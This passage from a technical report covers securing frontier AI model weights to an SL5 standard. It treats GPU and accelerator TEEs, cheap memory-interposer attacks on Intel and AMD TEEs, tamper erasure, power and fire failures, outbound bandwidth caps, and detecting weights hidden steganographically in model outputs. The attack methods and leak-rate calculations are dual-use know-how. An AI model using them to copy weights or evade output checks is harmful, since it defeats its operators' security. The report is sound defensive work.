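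### Why the size of the trusted base matters

The trusted computing base consists of every component that must work correctly for a protection to hold. An attacker has to defeat every layer of a layered defence but only one component of a trusted computing base, so each component added to the base makes the system weaker.

If each component has a 2% chance of containing an exploitable flaw, and the flaws are independent, the chance of at least one such flaw is 1 − 0.98³, or about 6%, with three components and 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, with ten. The 2% figure is invented, and real components differ greatly in size and quality, but each added component that could contain such a flaw raises the overall chance.

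Confidential inference on an NVIDIA system requires trusting the processor and its firmware, the operating system inside the confidential virtual machine, NVIDIA's driver, the software that runs the model, and the firmware of several small security processors in the GPU. It also requires trusting the key service and the tools that built the approved code. Its main benefit is that it does not require trusting the host's administrators.

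Some of this base is also hard to inspect, because NVIDIA publishes few details and keeps most of the relevant software closed. Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University had to reconstruct the system from patents, talks, open-source drivers and intercepted messages. In its own design, NVIDIA reduces the base by using a minimal operating system inside the virtual machine, which leaves fewer programs for an attacker to exploit.

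### Blackwell still depends on the host's processor

The SL5 design requires the accelerator to protect the weights by itself when the host is compromised. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips do not meet this requirement. Thiergart and colleagues found that both the isolation of Blackwell's memory and the verification of the code it runs depend on a trusted execution environment in the host's CPU. The SL5 draft instead calls for the accelerator to control which memory the host can reach, with no way for the host to override it.

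On the earlier H100, the GPU's protection depends on the confidential virtual machine, which holds the weights before they reach the GPU and has full authority to configure it. NVIDIA's driver runs inside the virtual machine and negotiates the secret from which the virtual machine and the GPU derive all their encryption keys. An attacker who breaks into the virtual machine therefore gets the readable weights or the means to obtain them, even though the GPU's own defences are intact. Gu and colleagues conclude that any compromise of the virtual machine undermines the GPU's protection.

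An attacker with administrator access to the host must still defeat the CPU's TEE to break into the virtual machine. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to do this. Gu and colleagues cite eight studies of AMD's technology and four of Intel's, published between 2022 and 2026. Some attacks use malicious interrupts, signals that make a processor stop what it is doing, and others run a protected program one instruction at a time to observe it. Manufacturers can often fix such flaws with firmware updates, but operators that install them late remain exposed to published attacks.

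If the CPU's TEE fails, the chance that the accelerator still keeps the weights secret is close to zero, even if attackers rarely break the accelerator itself. The CPU's TEE and Blackwell's memory protection should therefore count as one layer when estimating how much protection remains after a failure.

The host has another role in systems with many GPUs. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), a study of Blackwell's performance, reports that the host still manages the switches that connect the GPUs in the B300 version. The virtual machine can check the state of each GPU and the health status that the connections report. NVIDIA's older approach gave one customer a whole group of GPUs and treated the links between them as private, but its newer approach can divide a group among several customers. A company that keeps a whole server for its own weights doesn't need this sharing and can avoid some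 of the added risk by not using it.

### What a hostile host could observe on the H100

Gu and colleagues tested the boundary from the attacker's side by reading about 4.2 million positions in the region through which a host normally controls the GPU. About 8% returned data with confidential mode off, but only 1,042 (0.02%) did with it on. The block is therefore nearly complete, although no public document explains what the positions that remain readable do.

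NVIDIA encrypts the content of each command the driver sends to the GPU, but leaves some of the surrounding information readable in memory that the host can reach. An attacker could see when the driver issues commands, and could change the markers that show which command comes next, which might repeat, reorder or skip commands. The time taken by larger transfers also revealed something about their size. The signal that the GPU has finished erasing memory a job no longer needs is unprotected, so an attacker could tamper with it.

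Gu and colleagues did not extract any weights through these weaknesses, and they reported all their findings to NVIDIA. They were least certain about how model weights are protected in transit, which matters most here. CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs, moves the weights, and the relevant parts of it are closed source. They could infer that CUDA must encrypt the weights in transit, but could not confirm how well. They also tested only single H100s, so their results may not apply to Blackwell.

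### Ascend-CC takes the CPU out of the trusted base

In *Ascend-CC*, a research design from Huawei's Zurich laboratory and ETH Zurich, the accelerator is the only trusted part of the server. The host needs no TEE because it never handles readable weights or the key to them. Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024) built the design by changing the firmware and software of an existing accelerator, Huawei's Ascend 910A.

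The model's owner agrees on a key directly with the accelerator, which proves its identity with a secret installed at the factory. The host copies the encrypted weights into the accelerator's memory and commands it to run the model. The accelerator's firmware removes the host's access to that memory, confirms the removal, and only then decrypts the weights and runs the model. It encrypts the answer before giving the host access to the part of memory where the answer is stored. If the host interrupts the sequence, the weights stay encrypted or inaccessible to the host.

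However, the host still sends the accelerator its list of tasks. A compromised host could add a task that copies part of the weights into the model's output. Ascend-CC checks the tasks' programs and order against a sequence the model's owner has approved. If they don't match, the accelerator does not decrypt the weights. A design that trusts the CPU needs this check less, because protected software on the CPU issues the commands, but it has a larger trusted base.

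Dhar and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 0.1% on language models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. On a very small model, the slowdown reached 16% for short inputs because encryption took up a larger share of the running time. They processed one request at a time on a single accelerator with 32 gigabytes of memory, and the largest model ran out of memory on long inputs. Frontier models need many accelerators, so an SL5 version would also have to protect the links between them.

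The security evidence is weaker than the performance evidence. Dhar and colleagues argue informally that Ascend-CC is secure, and report no attempt by outsiders to break it. The accelerator also boots its own small Linux system, which must be trusted along with the rest of its firmware. Even so, the design matters for layered defences because a flaw in the host's CPU would no longer expose the weights. Thiergart and colleagues call the approach promising but warn that hardware features take years to develop, and they list as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be ready in time.

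### What a working TEE leaves open

Attestation proves which code is running in a TEE, but not that the code is safe. Customers' questions have to reach the model, so an outsider may be able to exploit a flaw in that code without controlling the host. An attacker who controls the host has more options, such as impersonating the outside services that programs in the TEE contact. Large libraries such as PyTorch, which many developers use to run models, are also inside the TEE, and a flaw in one of them can expose everything there.

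An attacker who compromises the build system can insert malicious code that receives an approved fingerprint. As a defence, Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend reproducible builds, in which two parties separately compile the same source code and check that the results are identical. They also recommend removing every library the program does not need.

Another gap is side channels, which are indirect signals, such as timing or power use, that reveal something about protected data. Earlier researchers reconstructed AI models by watching unencrypted traffic between a CPU and a GPU. Encryption makes this much harder but doesn't hide the traffic's timing or volume. Leaking terabytes of weights through faint signals would probably take very long, but the key is much smaller, so a slow side channel could be enough if it reached the key. Dhar and colleagues exclude side channels from their design's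 guarantees.

Operations that are harmless individually can also leak data in combination. One approved program might copy a block of numbers, and another might send out a block of numbers as its result. An attacker who can choose the order and the memory addresses can combine the two to send out the weights. According to Thiergart and colleagues, current commercial accelerators have no mechanism to prevent this. One remedy is to check the whole sequence of operations, as Ascend-CC does. The other is to merge many small operations into a few large programs and verify that these cannot leak data, either alone or together. An AI company could do this without the chipmaker's help, but its software would become more complicated.

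Both remedies suit a finished model that performs the same sequence of operations for every question. Research is harder to restrict, because researchers who study a model's inner workings constantly need new operations and may have good reasons to copy parts of the weights. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether such checks are feasible for training, fine-tuning and this kind of research.

### How much speed the protection costs

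Operators are unlikely to keep a protection that halves their output. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), two engineers at Confidential.ai measured the performance loss by running each job with and without protection on the same server, which had eight B200 GPUs and an Intel processor.

| Job | Loss of speed with protection on |
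|---|---|
| Serving a model on one GPU, tuned software | Under 1% |
| Serving a 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| Serving the same model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Serving a model on one GPU, software as shipped | About 35–39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

The large loss in the fourth row comes mostly from the software. In confidential mode, every command from the CPU to the GPU takes at least 12 microseconds longer, but the GPU's arithmetic is no slower. In a test program that sent about 181 commands for each step of generating text, protection made each step 2.41 times as long. When the program bundled all the commands into one, the step took only 1.04 times as long. Asad and Grunseid assumed the hardware was secure and did not measure how long attestation and start-up take, so their figures establish only that the slowdown from protection is tolerable.

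Tuning the software also creates a security risk. NVIDIA disables detailed performance tools in confidential mode because they could leak protected data, so Asad and Grunseid had to turn on the GPU's debug mode to see what was taking some of the time. An AI company's engineers will want to do the same, but they can use a model with no value. The key service should not release the key to real weights while debug mode is on.

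Protection adds more overhead to training because the GPUs constantly exchange data over encrypted links. A company might avoid that 10–13% overhead by training without protection and encrypting the weights afterwards. Readable checkpoints would then exist on ordinary hosts throughout training, and perhaps in backups for longer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise such companies to secure the training servers as well as they can and to destroy the readable copies once the encrypted version is ready. Until those copies are destroyed, an attacker with administrator access to a training host can copy the weights without having to get past a TEE.

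## What protects the weights when physical security fails?

Chipmakers build trusted execution environments (TEEs) to keep out an attacker who controls a server's software. An intruder who reaches the racks, or a technician with a reason to open them, can also attach equipment to the hardware. Researchers have used such equipment, costing less than $1,000, to defeat the TEEs in current Intel and AMD server processors.

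Once physical security has failed, the weights are safe only where they are encrypted and the intruder can't get the key. This is fairly easy to arrange for a disk but harder for a running machine, which has to decrypt the weights to use them. The machine's protection depends on whether it can detect tampering and erase its keys and memory in time.

### Four attacks through the memory slots

A TEE encrypts its data in the server's main memory, which sits in removable modules. Each of these four attacks uses an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot and can monitor or interfere with the traffic between them.

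| Attack | Equipment and time | Processors and memory | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Under $1,000; under 45 minutes | Intel SGX, older DDR4 memory | An attestation key |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, DDR4 | Power to read and alter memory protected by SGX; a break of SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000; about 15 minutes | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, current DDR5 memory | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |
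| DDRop (2026) | Under $200; minutes to install | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | Control of TDX virtual machines and forged attestations; less on AMD |

SGX, Intel's older technology, protects part of a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. The times for WireTap and TEE.fail come from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of Ritual, a company that uses TEEs. The price of Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven, the Belgian university where part of the team behind the attack works. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the attack affects all systems with DDR4 memory.

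The interposer sees only encrypted data, but the encryption has two weaknesses. One is that it is deterministic. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for limiting physical attacks, explains that the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted block until the key changes. An observer who sees a block repeat knows the value has repeated, which can be enough to work out a short secret such as a signing key.

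The other weakness is that the processor can't verify that the data it reads back is the latest version it wrote. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) exploited this by dropping some writes, so the processor kept using old data that still decrypted correctly. On Intel's TDX, the attack could put a protected virtual machine into debug mode, which exposes its contents.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) watched a server's memory using second-hand equipment and simple soldering tools. An earlier estimate of about $170,000 had suggested that this would take a well-funded laboratory. De Meulemeester and colleagues, whose own board runs at full speed, describe earlier DDR5 equipment as bulky and say that it had to slow the memory down, which made it easier to notice.

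DDRop requires control of the server's software as well as physical access, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. TEE.fail also involved changes to the operating system. An operator can therefore make these attacks harder by ensuring that nobody who administers the hosts can also open them, because an insider would then need an accomplice or a separate break-in.

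Neither chipmaker plans to fix the problem in existing processors. Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by saying that such attacks are outside the scope of its memory encryption, and that it would not issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) took the same position on the newer processors. AMD also considers the attacks out of scope and plans no firmware updates, according to the Ritual employee's essay. When DDRop appeared, both companies again cited physical access as their reason.

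Intel recommends an integrity mode, available on its fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. It has also told Chuang and colleagues that no update can change how current processors encrypt memory. Software fixes have a poor record against these attacks. SecurityWeek reports that BadRAM, a 2024 attack by the researchers who later built Battering RAM, broke AMD's protection with $10 of equipment. Intel and AMD responded with software fixes, which Battering RAM bypassed.

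### Why one attestation key can be worth more than one machine's memory

An attacker who reads one machine's memory gets whatever that machine held, but one who extracts its attestation key can also sign reports certifying any computer as a genuine TEE running approved code. Chuang and colleagues used a report from a GPU in a different computer to pass NVIDIA's attestation while running jobs without TEE protection. A key service that accepted such reports would send the decryption key for the weights to the attacker's machine.

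The attacker may not have to enter the AI company's building to get an attestation key. They could buy a server with the same type of processor and extract its key in their own laboratory, where the company's guards cannot stop them. They would still need a copy of the encrypted weights and a connection to the key service, and an air gap makes both much harder to get. The Ritual employee's essay makes the same point about hosting companies, arguing that without a statement of who controls the hardware, a report from a rented server looks just like one from a server in an attacker's garage.

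The key service could accept reports only from listed processors in known locations. Chuang and colleagues recommend keeping such a list, and Intel says machine owners can show during attestation which machines they control. Intel has also published a way for a hosting company to sign a statement that it controls a given processor. According to the essay, the tools for this had not shipped, and nobody had announced an equivalent for AMD. An AI company that owns its data centres doesn't have to wait for them, because it can record each processor's identity during installation.

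The more processors the key service accepts, the more likely it is that a key will leak. Suppose each processor has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of being in an attacker's hands long enough to lose its key. If the service accepts 10,000 processors, the chance that at least one key leaks is 1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5% a year. If it accepts only the 100 processors that serve the most valuable model, the chance is about 0.1%. These figures are invented, and they assume that the processors fail independently, but an insider who can open one rack can probably open the next one too.

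Sharing a key between machines creates a similar risk, even without a forged report. Secret Network, a blockchain system, gave every participating machine the same master key inside a TEE. Chuang and colleagues took a private key from one machine and used it to obtain the network's master key. When a model runs across eight servers, giving each server only the key to its own eighth of the weights avoids part of this problem.

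### Why chipmakers exclude physical attacks

The exclusion stems partly from the need to protect large amounts of memory. Intel's earlier version of SGX, for personal computers, resisted this kind of attack because its encryption changed with every write. Chuang and colleagues say that Intel gave up this protection on servers to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. A large AI model would not fit into 512 megabytes, so TEEs would be of little use for protecting its weights without the increase.

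Chipmakers also expect someone else to guard the machine. In most cloud services, one company owns the building and runs the software that manages the virtual machines. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's technology, explains that a customer trusts this company not to attack the hardware but does not trust its management software. There is some logic to this, because one administrator might be able to change software unnoticed, while someone attacking a server in a well-run data centre has to get equipment past guards and cameras, attach it to a live machine and take the results away. The Ritual employee's essay argues that such a physical attack usually involves several people and is hard to do without leaving traces.

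A complete defence would also be very difficult to build. Somebody who owns a chip can disturb its power supply or open its package and probe the silicon, so better memory encryption would block only the cheapest attacks.

These are good reasons for an ordinary cloud customer to accept the exclusion, but they don't help much at SL5, where the attacker may have years to recruit several insiders. They are weaker still for a developer whose customers insist on running its model on their own servers. Those customers have the machines, as much time as they want and perhaps a motive to copy the weights.

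### Tamper detection, shielding and erasure

Makers of cryptographic equipment have defended against physical attacks for much longer. Their devices often use zeroization, which means erasing keys or data when tampering is detected. FIPS 140-3, the US standard for devices and software that handle cryptographic keys, has four levels. The main physical requirements for hardware are roughly these.

| Level | Physical protection |
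|---|---|
| 1 | Production-quality parts, with no special defence against handling |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show visible signs of tampering |
| 3 | A strong case, and erasure of unprotected keys when somebody opens a cover or door |
| 4 | Detection of a break-in from any direction, with immediate erasure, and protection against abnormal temperature and voltage |

Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 draft requires at least Level 3 for the network encryptors that link separate sites. A Level 3 encryptor should erase its keys if an intruder opens it. The draft says that encryptors with the National Security Agency's Type 1 certification, a higher standard, may be preferable if the government cooperates.

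The requirements for accelerators are much vaguer. The draft calls for tamper protection wherever readable data exists, including the arithmetic cores, but lets each operator choose the mechanism. It says only that the response "may include" zeroization. FIPS 140-3 can't simply fill this gap, because it covers the protection of keys and cryptographic functions, and an accelerator also holds a large amount of readable model data.

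Erasing the key protects an encrypted disk but not weights the accelerator has already decrypted, so the machine also has to clear its working memory. An accelerator with 192 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second could in principle overwrite all of it in about 24 milliseconds. A disk that writes 5 gigabytes per second would need more than six minutes to overwrite 2 terabytes, and solid-state drives may keep old copies in spare areas. For storage, it is better to encrypt everything from the start and erase the key than to overwrite the data.

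A tamper sensor needs power. Equipment that has to protect its keys while unplugged can keep them in battery-powered memory, where a sensor can erase them at any time. The keys also disappear when the battery runs out, so the operator has to replace batteries on schedule.

Electronic equipment gives off faint radio signals, and a nearby attacker may be able to extract sensitive information from them. The SL5 draft requires shielded racks for systems in weight enclaves that process protected models. The racks must reduce the signals by 100 decibels, a factor of 10 billion in power, between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz. They are useful if an explosion or a break-in has damaged the shielding in the room's walls, but they don't protect against someone who opens the rack door.

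Technicians open racks for legitimate reasons too. Hardware in large AI data centres fails daily, so a sensor that erased keys at every opening would go off constantly. A dishonest technician could exploit a maintenance mode that turned the sensor off. A safer procedure is to clear the keys and weights from a server before anyone opens it, then inspect the server before restoring them. The inspection has to include the hardware, because a server with an interposer installed can still produce a valid attestation. New servers need the same inspection, because somebody could have installed a device before delivery. Thiergart and colleagues want operators to examine critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, for instance with X-rays and electrical tests.

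### Secure weight modules

In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked a "tamper-proof secure weight module" (SWM) eighth among the most important areas for work in AI security. Wider use of confidential computing ranked fourth. The agenda briefly describes the module as specialised, "tamper-resistant" hardware that protects weights against theft or misuse. "Tamper-resistant" is more realistic than "tamper-proof", because no known device can withstand an attacker with unlimited time in a good laboratory.

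An SWM would have to do much more than a hardware security module, which handles only a few keys. If it only stored the weights, it would have to send them to an ordinary accelerator, where an intruder could attack them. If it also ran the model, it would need the accelerators inside its protective case. A current data-centre accelerator gives off about a kilowatt of heat, so pipes or air ducts would have to pass through the case and the sensors around it. Fast links to other modules would have to pass through too. Designers could treat a rack as the module, but then a single failed part could mean clearing and opening the whole rack.

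*AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, a November 2026 press release on TechPowerUp, announces tamper-resistant versions of AMD's Versal AI Edge chips, which AMD says protect critical information against sophisticated physical attacks. These chips are for AI in devices outside the data centre and could not run a frontier model, and a manufacturer's announcement is not evidence that the protection works. It does suggest that AMD will design against physical attacks when it sees demand for that protection.

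### What happens when the power fails

A fire, a flood or a military strike, such as those on data centres in the Gulf, can disable the outer layers of defence without anyone trying to steal the weights. The weights could then be stolen, because doors may be open, cameras off and strangers in the building.

| Component | Without mains power | Consequence for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic locks | Unlock or stay locked, depending on their design | An intruder may be able to walk in |
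| Alarms | Run on batteries for a limited time | Protection ends when the batteries do, unless guards take over |
| Cameras | Stop if the network switch that powers them stops | The operator can't tell later who touched the racks |
| Servers | Run on batteries until generators start, or shut down | Readable weights stay in memory as long as servers run |
| Volatile memory | Loses its contents, usually within seconds or minutes | Readable weights disappear |
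| Encrypted disks | Lock when the server loses the key from its memory | The data stays secret if the key is elsewhere |

Backup power keeps the service running but also keeps the weights readable. Secrecy is most at risk when a building's batteries power the servers for longer than they power the locks and alarms. An operator can avoid this by giving the alarms the longest-lasting supply and shutting down the servers that hold the weights before the alarms fail.

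Losing power is a crude form of zeroization, and it is not instant. Halderman and colleagues showed in 2008 that ordinary memory chips keep their contents for seconds or longer after a computer is switched off, and for much longer if they are cold. This matters less for a TEE's main memory, because the remaining data is encrypted and the processor has lost the key. The accelerator's own memory is harder to remove because it sits inside the same package as the chip.

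An encrypted disk locks when the power goes off, but it may unlock again at the next start. Many servers keep the disk key in a security chip on the motherboard, which releases it automatically when the approved software starts. This works well against someone who steals only the disk, but a thief who takes the whole server also gets the chip that unlocks it. If the server instead has to request its key from a service in another protected place, the operator can refuse the request.

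Relying on a key service to unlock the servers makes restarting slower and more fragile. After a complete outage, every server needs a key at the same time, and none can work until the key service does. The key service must not depend on anything that needs a key from it, such as an encrypted disk or a login system on one of the locked servers.

### Doors that have to open

A control is fail-secure if it blocks access when it stops working, and fail-open if it allows access. Lock manufacturers usually call a lock that opens without power "fail-safe", meaning safe for the people inside. A magnetic lock needs power to hold the door shut, so it opens in a power cut. An electric strike, which holds or releases the latch in the door frame, can be either fail-secure or fail-open.

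In a fire, people have to be able to get out without a badge, a key or electricity. A door can stay locked from the outside while a mechanical handle opens it from the inside, which limits the conflict with security. The conflict is harder to resolve at the entrance to the SL5 Red Zone, where one of two interlocking doors normally stays shut while the other is open. If people have to escape that way, a fire alarm may need to release both doors, and then anyone who can set off the alarm can open the entrance. A separate emergency exit with an alarm and no outside handle reduces the problem.

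Thiergart and colleagues allow windows in the Red Zone only where safety codes require them. These windows must stay shut and have shielding against radio signals and observation.

Designers have more freedom with the inner layers, since nobody's escape depends on a weight enclave's network connection. They can make an outbound limit block all traffic if it breaks, and make a key service refuse to release the key if it can't check an attestation. The building should fail open where people need to leave, while everything that protects only data should fail secure. Because the doors open in a fire, the operator has to assume that the outer layers will be gone and check that the inner ones don't rely on them.

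Failing secure can also keep out the people who come to repair the damage. In October 2021, a mistake during routine maintenance disconnected Facebook's data centres from the internet for about six hours. Facebook's engineers later wrote that security at the buildings slowed entry, and that the equipment was hard to modify even on site. An AI company could lose much more time if its locks, logins and keys all depended on the failed network. It needs a way in that works without the network, such as mechanical keys in a guarded safe that takes two people to open.

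### When fire crews enter

The SL5 rules on escorting visitors and logging what they do cannot be followed during a serious fire. Firefighters need to enter immediately, with bulky equipment and radios, and may have to break through walls. Their safety and that of anyone inside come first. Similarly, the official commentary on two-person rules that Thiergart and colleagues reproduce advises organisations to consider the risk of requiring two approvals when public safety needs an immediate response.

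The operator can protect the weights by clearing and shutting down the machines before firefighters arrive. An alarm from two detectors in the same area could trigger a system that moves work to another site, clears the accelerators' memory and cuts power to the racks. The firefighters would then find encrypted disks and empty processors. They also want the power off for their own safety. When OVHcloud's data centre in Strasbourg burned in March 2021, it took hours to cut the electricity completely, partly because the building had no single cutoff switch.

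An impostor in protective clothing is unlikely but possible, and an insider might exploit the confusion without a disguise. TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes and DDRop's board only minutes to install, so an hour without cameras is long enough for either. The operator should therefore assume that somebody may have handled any rack in an unobserved room. Staff can count people in and out, check the seals and look inside the servers before the key service accepts them again. If the fire affected thousands of servers, these checks could take weeks, and the operator might decide it is quicker to replace the ones used for the most valuable models.

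### Erasing keys as an attack

An attacker who can't steal the weights can still use zeroization to stop the service. Shaking a rack, heating it or cutting its power may be enough to trigger the sensors. An attacker with access to the management zone might send an erasure command remotely. If the erased key was the only copy, the encrypted weights can't be recovered.

With 1,000 protected modules that each raise a false alarm once in 20 years, an operator would see about 50 false alarms a year. Each one is a minor nuisance if it erases the keys on a single server, because the operator can restore them after an inspection. If each alarm erased the keys across the whole site, the operator would soon turn the sensors off, and an attacker could deliberately cause false alarms to make that happen.

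The most important limit on automatic erasure is that it should destroy only working copies of keys. A recovery copy must be kept where the same alarm can't trigger its erasure. A mistaken erasure then interrupts service for hours, while a missed break-in could permanently end the model's secrecy, so the operator can accept more false alarms from sensitive sensors on individual machines.

Erasing more machines should require stronger evidence of a break-in. Suppose two sensors each detect 90% of real break-ins and miss them independently. If either sensor can trigger erasure, the system responds to 99% of break-ins but also to every false alarm from either one. If both have to agree, it responds to only 81%, with far fewer false alarms. A sensible design would let either sensor trigger the erasure of one server, require both to agree before erasing a room, and require two people to approve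 the erasure of a whole site. After an alarm, the key service should also stop sending keys to the machine until somebody has examined it. Otherwise, an attacker could trigger the erasure, wait for the new key and try again.

Unusual heat more often means a cooling failure than a break-in, and FIPS 140-3 allows a device to respond to abnormal temperatures by shutting down instead of erasing its keys. A server that shuts down when it overheats, and erases its keys only when somebody opens its case, will keep its keys if someone attacks the cooling system.

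## Can limits on outgoing data stop an attacker who has reached the weights?

An attacker who has defeated the accelerator's protection can read the weights, but the weights are still inside the enclave. To steal them, the attacker must move terabytes out through the enclave's connections. An outbound rate limit caps how fast that data can leave.

A low enough cap on outgoing data can delay the theft of the weights for months or years if it covers every exit and the model's normal output is small. A model that serves the public sends out so much text that an attacker could hide the weights in it, so the operator also has to check what the text contains. Neither measure does much to protect secrets that are only a few bytes or sentences long.

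### Size divided by leak rate

Exfiltration is the unauthorised copying of data out of a protected system. The least time it can take is the amount of data divided by the rate at which data can leave:

time = (8 × S) / (c × n × r)

Here S is the size of the weights in bytes (the 8 converts bytes to bits), c is the factor by which the attacker can compress them, n is the number of exits, and r is the limit on each exit in bits per second.

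One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so sending it through a single exit limited to 1 megabit per second (Mbit/s) takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. The table shows how quickly that time falls.

| Exits | Data to move | Least time |
|---|---|---|
| One exit at 1 Mbit/s | 1 TB | 93 days |
| Ten exits at 1 Mbit/s each | 1 TB | 9 days |
| Ten exits at 1 Mbit/s each, weights compressed fourfold | 250 GB | 2 days |
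| Ten exits sharing one limit of 1 Mbit/s, weights compressed fourfold | 250 GB | 23 days |
| A public service that sends out 1 TB a day, weights compressed fourfold | 250 GB | 6 hours |

Fourfold compression is realistic, since people who run models on small computers often store each number in 4 bits instead of 16, and the model usually gets only a little worse. If a company already stores its weights in 8 or 4 bits, the attacker has less room to compress them further. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) lists making weights harder to compress among the possible defences, but calls strict upload limits one of the most straightforward and effective.

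The number of exits matters even more, because an attacker can use them all at once. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 10,000 compromised servers that each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights. If each server had its own limit of 1 Mbit/s, together they could send out a terabyte in about 13 minutes. The operator therefore needs a cap on the total across all exits, including easily overlooked ones such as maintenance links, log collection and backups.

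*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, an adversary can't steal more than 10 GB of anything, whatever the method of attack. This makes a cap on outgoing data very useful as an inner layer. Most defences assume the attacker has not yet broken some other part of the system, but a cap, as long as it holds, sets the same limit on theft whether the attack involves a dishonest administrator, a flaw in the accelerator or a forged login.

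A designer can also choose how long stealing the weights should take and calculate the cap from that. If an attacker can compress a 1 TB model fourfold, making the theft take at least five years means limiting all exits combined to about 12.7 kilobits per second, or about 400 tokens of plain text per second at four bytes per token. A small research team could work within this cap, but a company running thousands of AI agents could not, unless most of what the agents write stays inside.

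### The hardware limit in the SL5 draft

Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the cap on outgoing data at the boundary of each weight enclave, so that it prevents theft "even if attempts go undetected". A cap set in a network switch would be weaker, because an attacker who had taken over the management zone could raise it, which they couldn't do on a link whose electronics can't run any faster. The draft leaves the size of the cap to each operator, who should base it on the size of the model and the expected attacker.

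The cap on outgoing data works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclave. Otherwise, the draft calls for other controls. If the weights are 1 TB and the enclave has to send out 1 GB a day, a cap set at that level would force an attacker to take about 1,000 days to extract the uncompressed weights. If the enclave has to send out 1 TB a day, the attacker would need only one day.

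Much of the design effort therefore goes into sending out less data. Thiergart and colleagues suggest placing systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave, so that their traffic never crosses the boundary. They also suggest removing the model's working notes from its answers and combining many results into a summary. A model in the enclave could write only the plan of an experiment, which less capable models in the wider SL5 Network would then carry out.

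Compressing the answers also helps, because text compresses better than weights do. If ordinary answers shrink eightfold before they reach the boundary, the operator can set the cap eight times lower without reducing what users receive, and the theft takes eight times as long. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* extends this with a layered design. The most capable model only answers questions from a weaker gateway model, within a strict bit limit, and the gateway writes the full reply. The gateway's weights have a looser limit, but they are worth less to a thief.

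Transfers that exceed the cap have to travel on encrypted physical media, and enclaves at different sites cannot be directly networked. This could make it impossible to train one model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues mention a speculative workaround in which the sites exchange training updates once a day on physical media. The exemption for physical media also gives data another way out, since a single drive can carry more than the link could in months. The cap doesn't protect these transfers, so their security depends on the encryption, the key and the people handling the drive.

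A cap also puts availability at risk, because an attacker inside the enclave can fill the narrow link with junk data and block the real results. Doing so could expose the attacker, however, so it would be a poor choice for one who wants to stay hidden.

### Anthropic's bandwidth controls

At least one AI company has adopted a version of this. In May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls under its AI Safety Level 3, which is part of the company's own scale and does not correspond to RAND's SL3. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes "preliminary" limits on bandwidth out of the environments that hold model weights. The announcement gives no figure for the limits.

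These controls still depend on detecting the theft. Unusual bandwidth use reveals a possible attempt, and security systems can then block the traffic. Anthropic expects to lower the limits over time until an attacker would struggle to get the weights out before being detected, even after compromising much of the rest of the company's systems. The SL5 cap is stricter because it is meant to hold even if the theft goes undetected.

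In its fuller report on the same controls, Anthropic calls them experimental and treats them as a step towards the air-gapped networks it thinks it may eventually need. It also excludes state attackers and "sophisticated insiders" from what the whole set of controls is meant to stop. Sophisticated insiders include anyone who has lasting access to the systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access to them. These people are the most likely to be inside the enclave with only the cap in their way, so the published claims do not cover the case that matters most here.

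Limiting outgoing data had a benefit that didn't depend on the figures. Anthropic first had to find out where data was leaving its systems, and it says this work improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

A public service can't cap outgoing data tightly enough for the cap alone to stop theft. Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, look for a way to protect such a service when an attacker fully controls the server that runs the model. The attacker could use steganography, hiding pieces of the weights in normal-looking replies to an accomplice posing as a customer. If two words fit a sentence equally well, the choice between them can send one bit.

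Simple filters catch only crude attempts to hide data in text. A filter can look for long strings of digits, or use another language model to flag text that reads strangely, but a careful attacker replaces words only where the substitute reads just as naturally.

The proposed defence relies on how language models generate text. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one using a random number. A starting value, called a seed, determines the whole sequence of random numbers. With the same model, question and seed, a second computer should pick the same tokens. If a compromised server picks different tokens to carry a message, its output will differ from the second computer's.

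The checking works in these steps:

1. The gateway logs every question, every answer and the seed.
2. A separate verification server, isolated from the one that runs the model, draws a random sample from the log.
3. It runs a trusted copy of the model over each question and answer in a single pass, which gives the probabilities at every position.
4. It uses the seed to work out which token the server should have picked at each position, and flags tokens that an honest server would be very unlikely to have produced.

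Checking a response takes much less computing time than generating it, because the verification server processes the finished text all at once instead of producing it token by token. Rinberg and colleagues put the speedup at three to ten times. Checking only a random sample of messages saves even more time. If 1% of messages carry stolen data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 12,460 has a 99% chance of including at least 100. A service that sends out 1 TB a day in 2-kilobyte messages sends 500 million messages, so even the larger sample is only about 0.0025% of a day's traffic.

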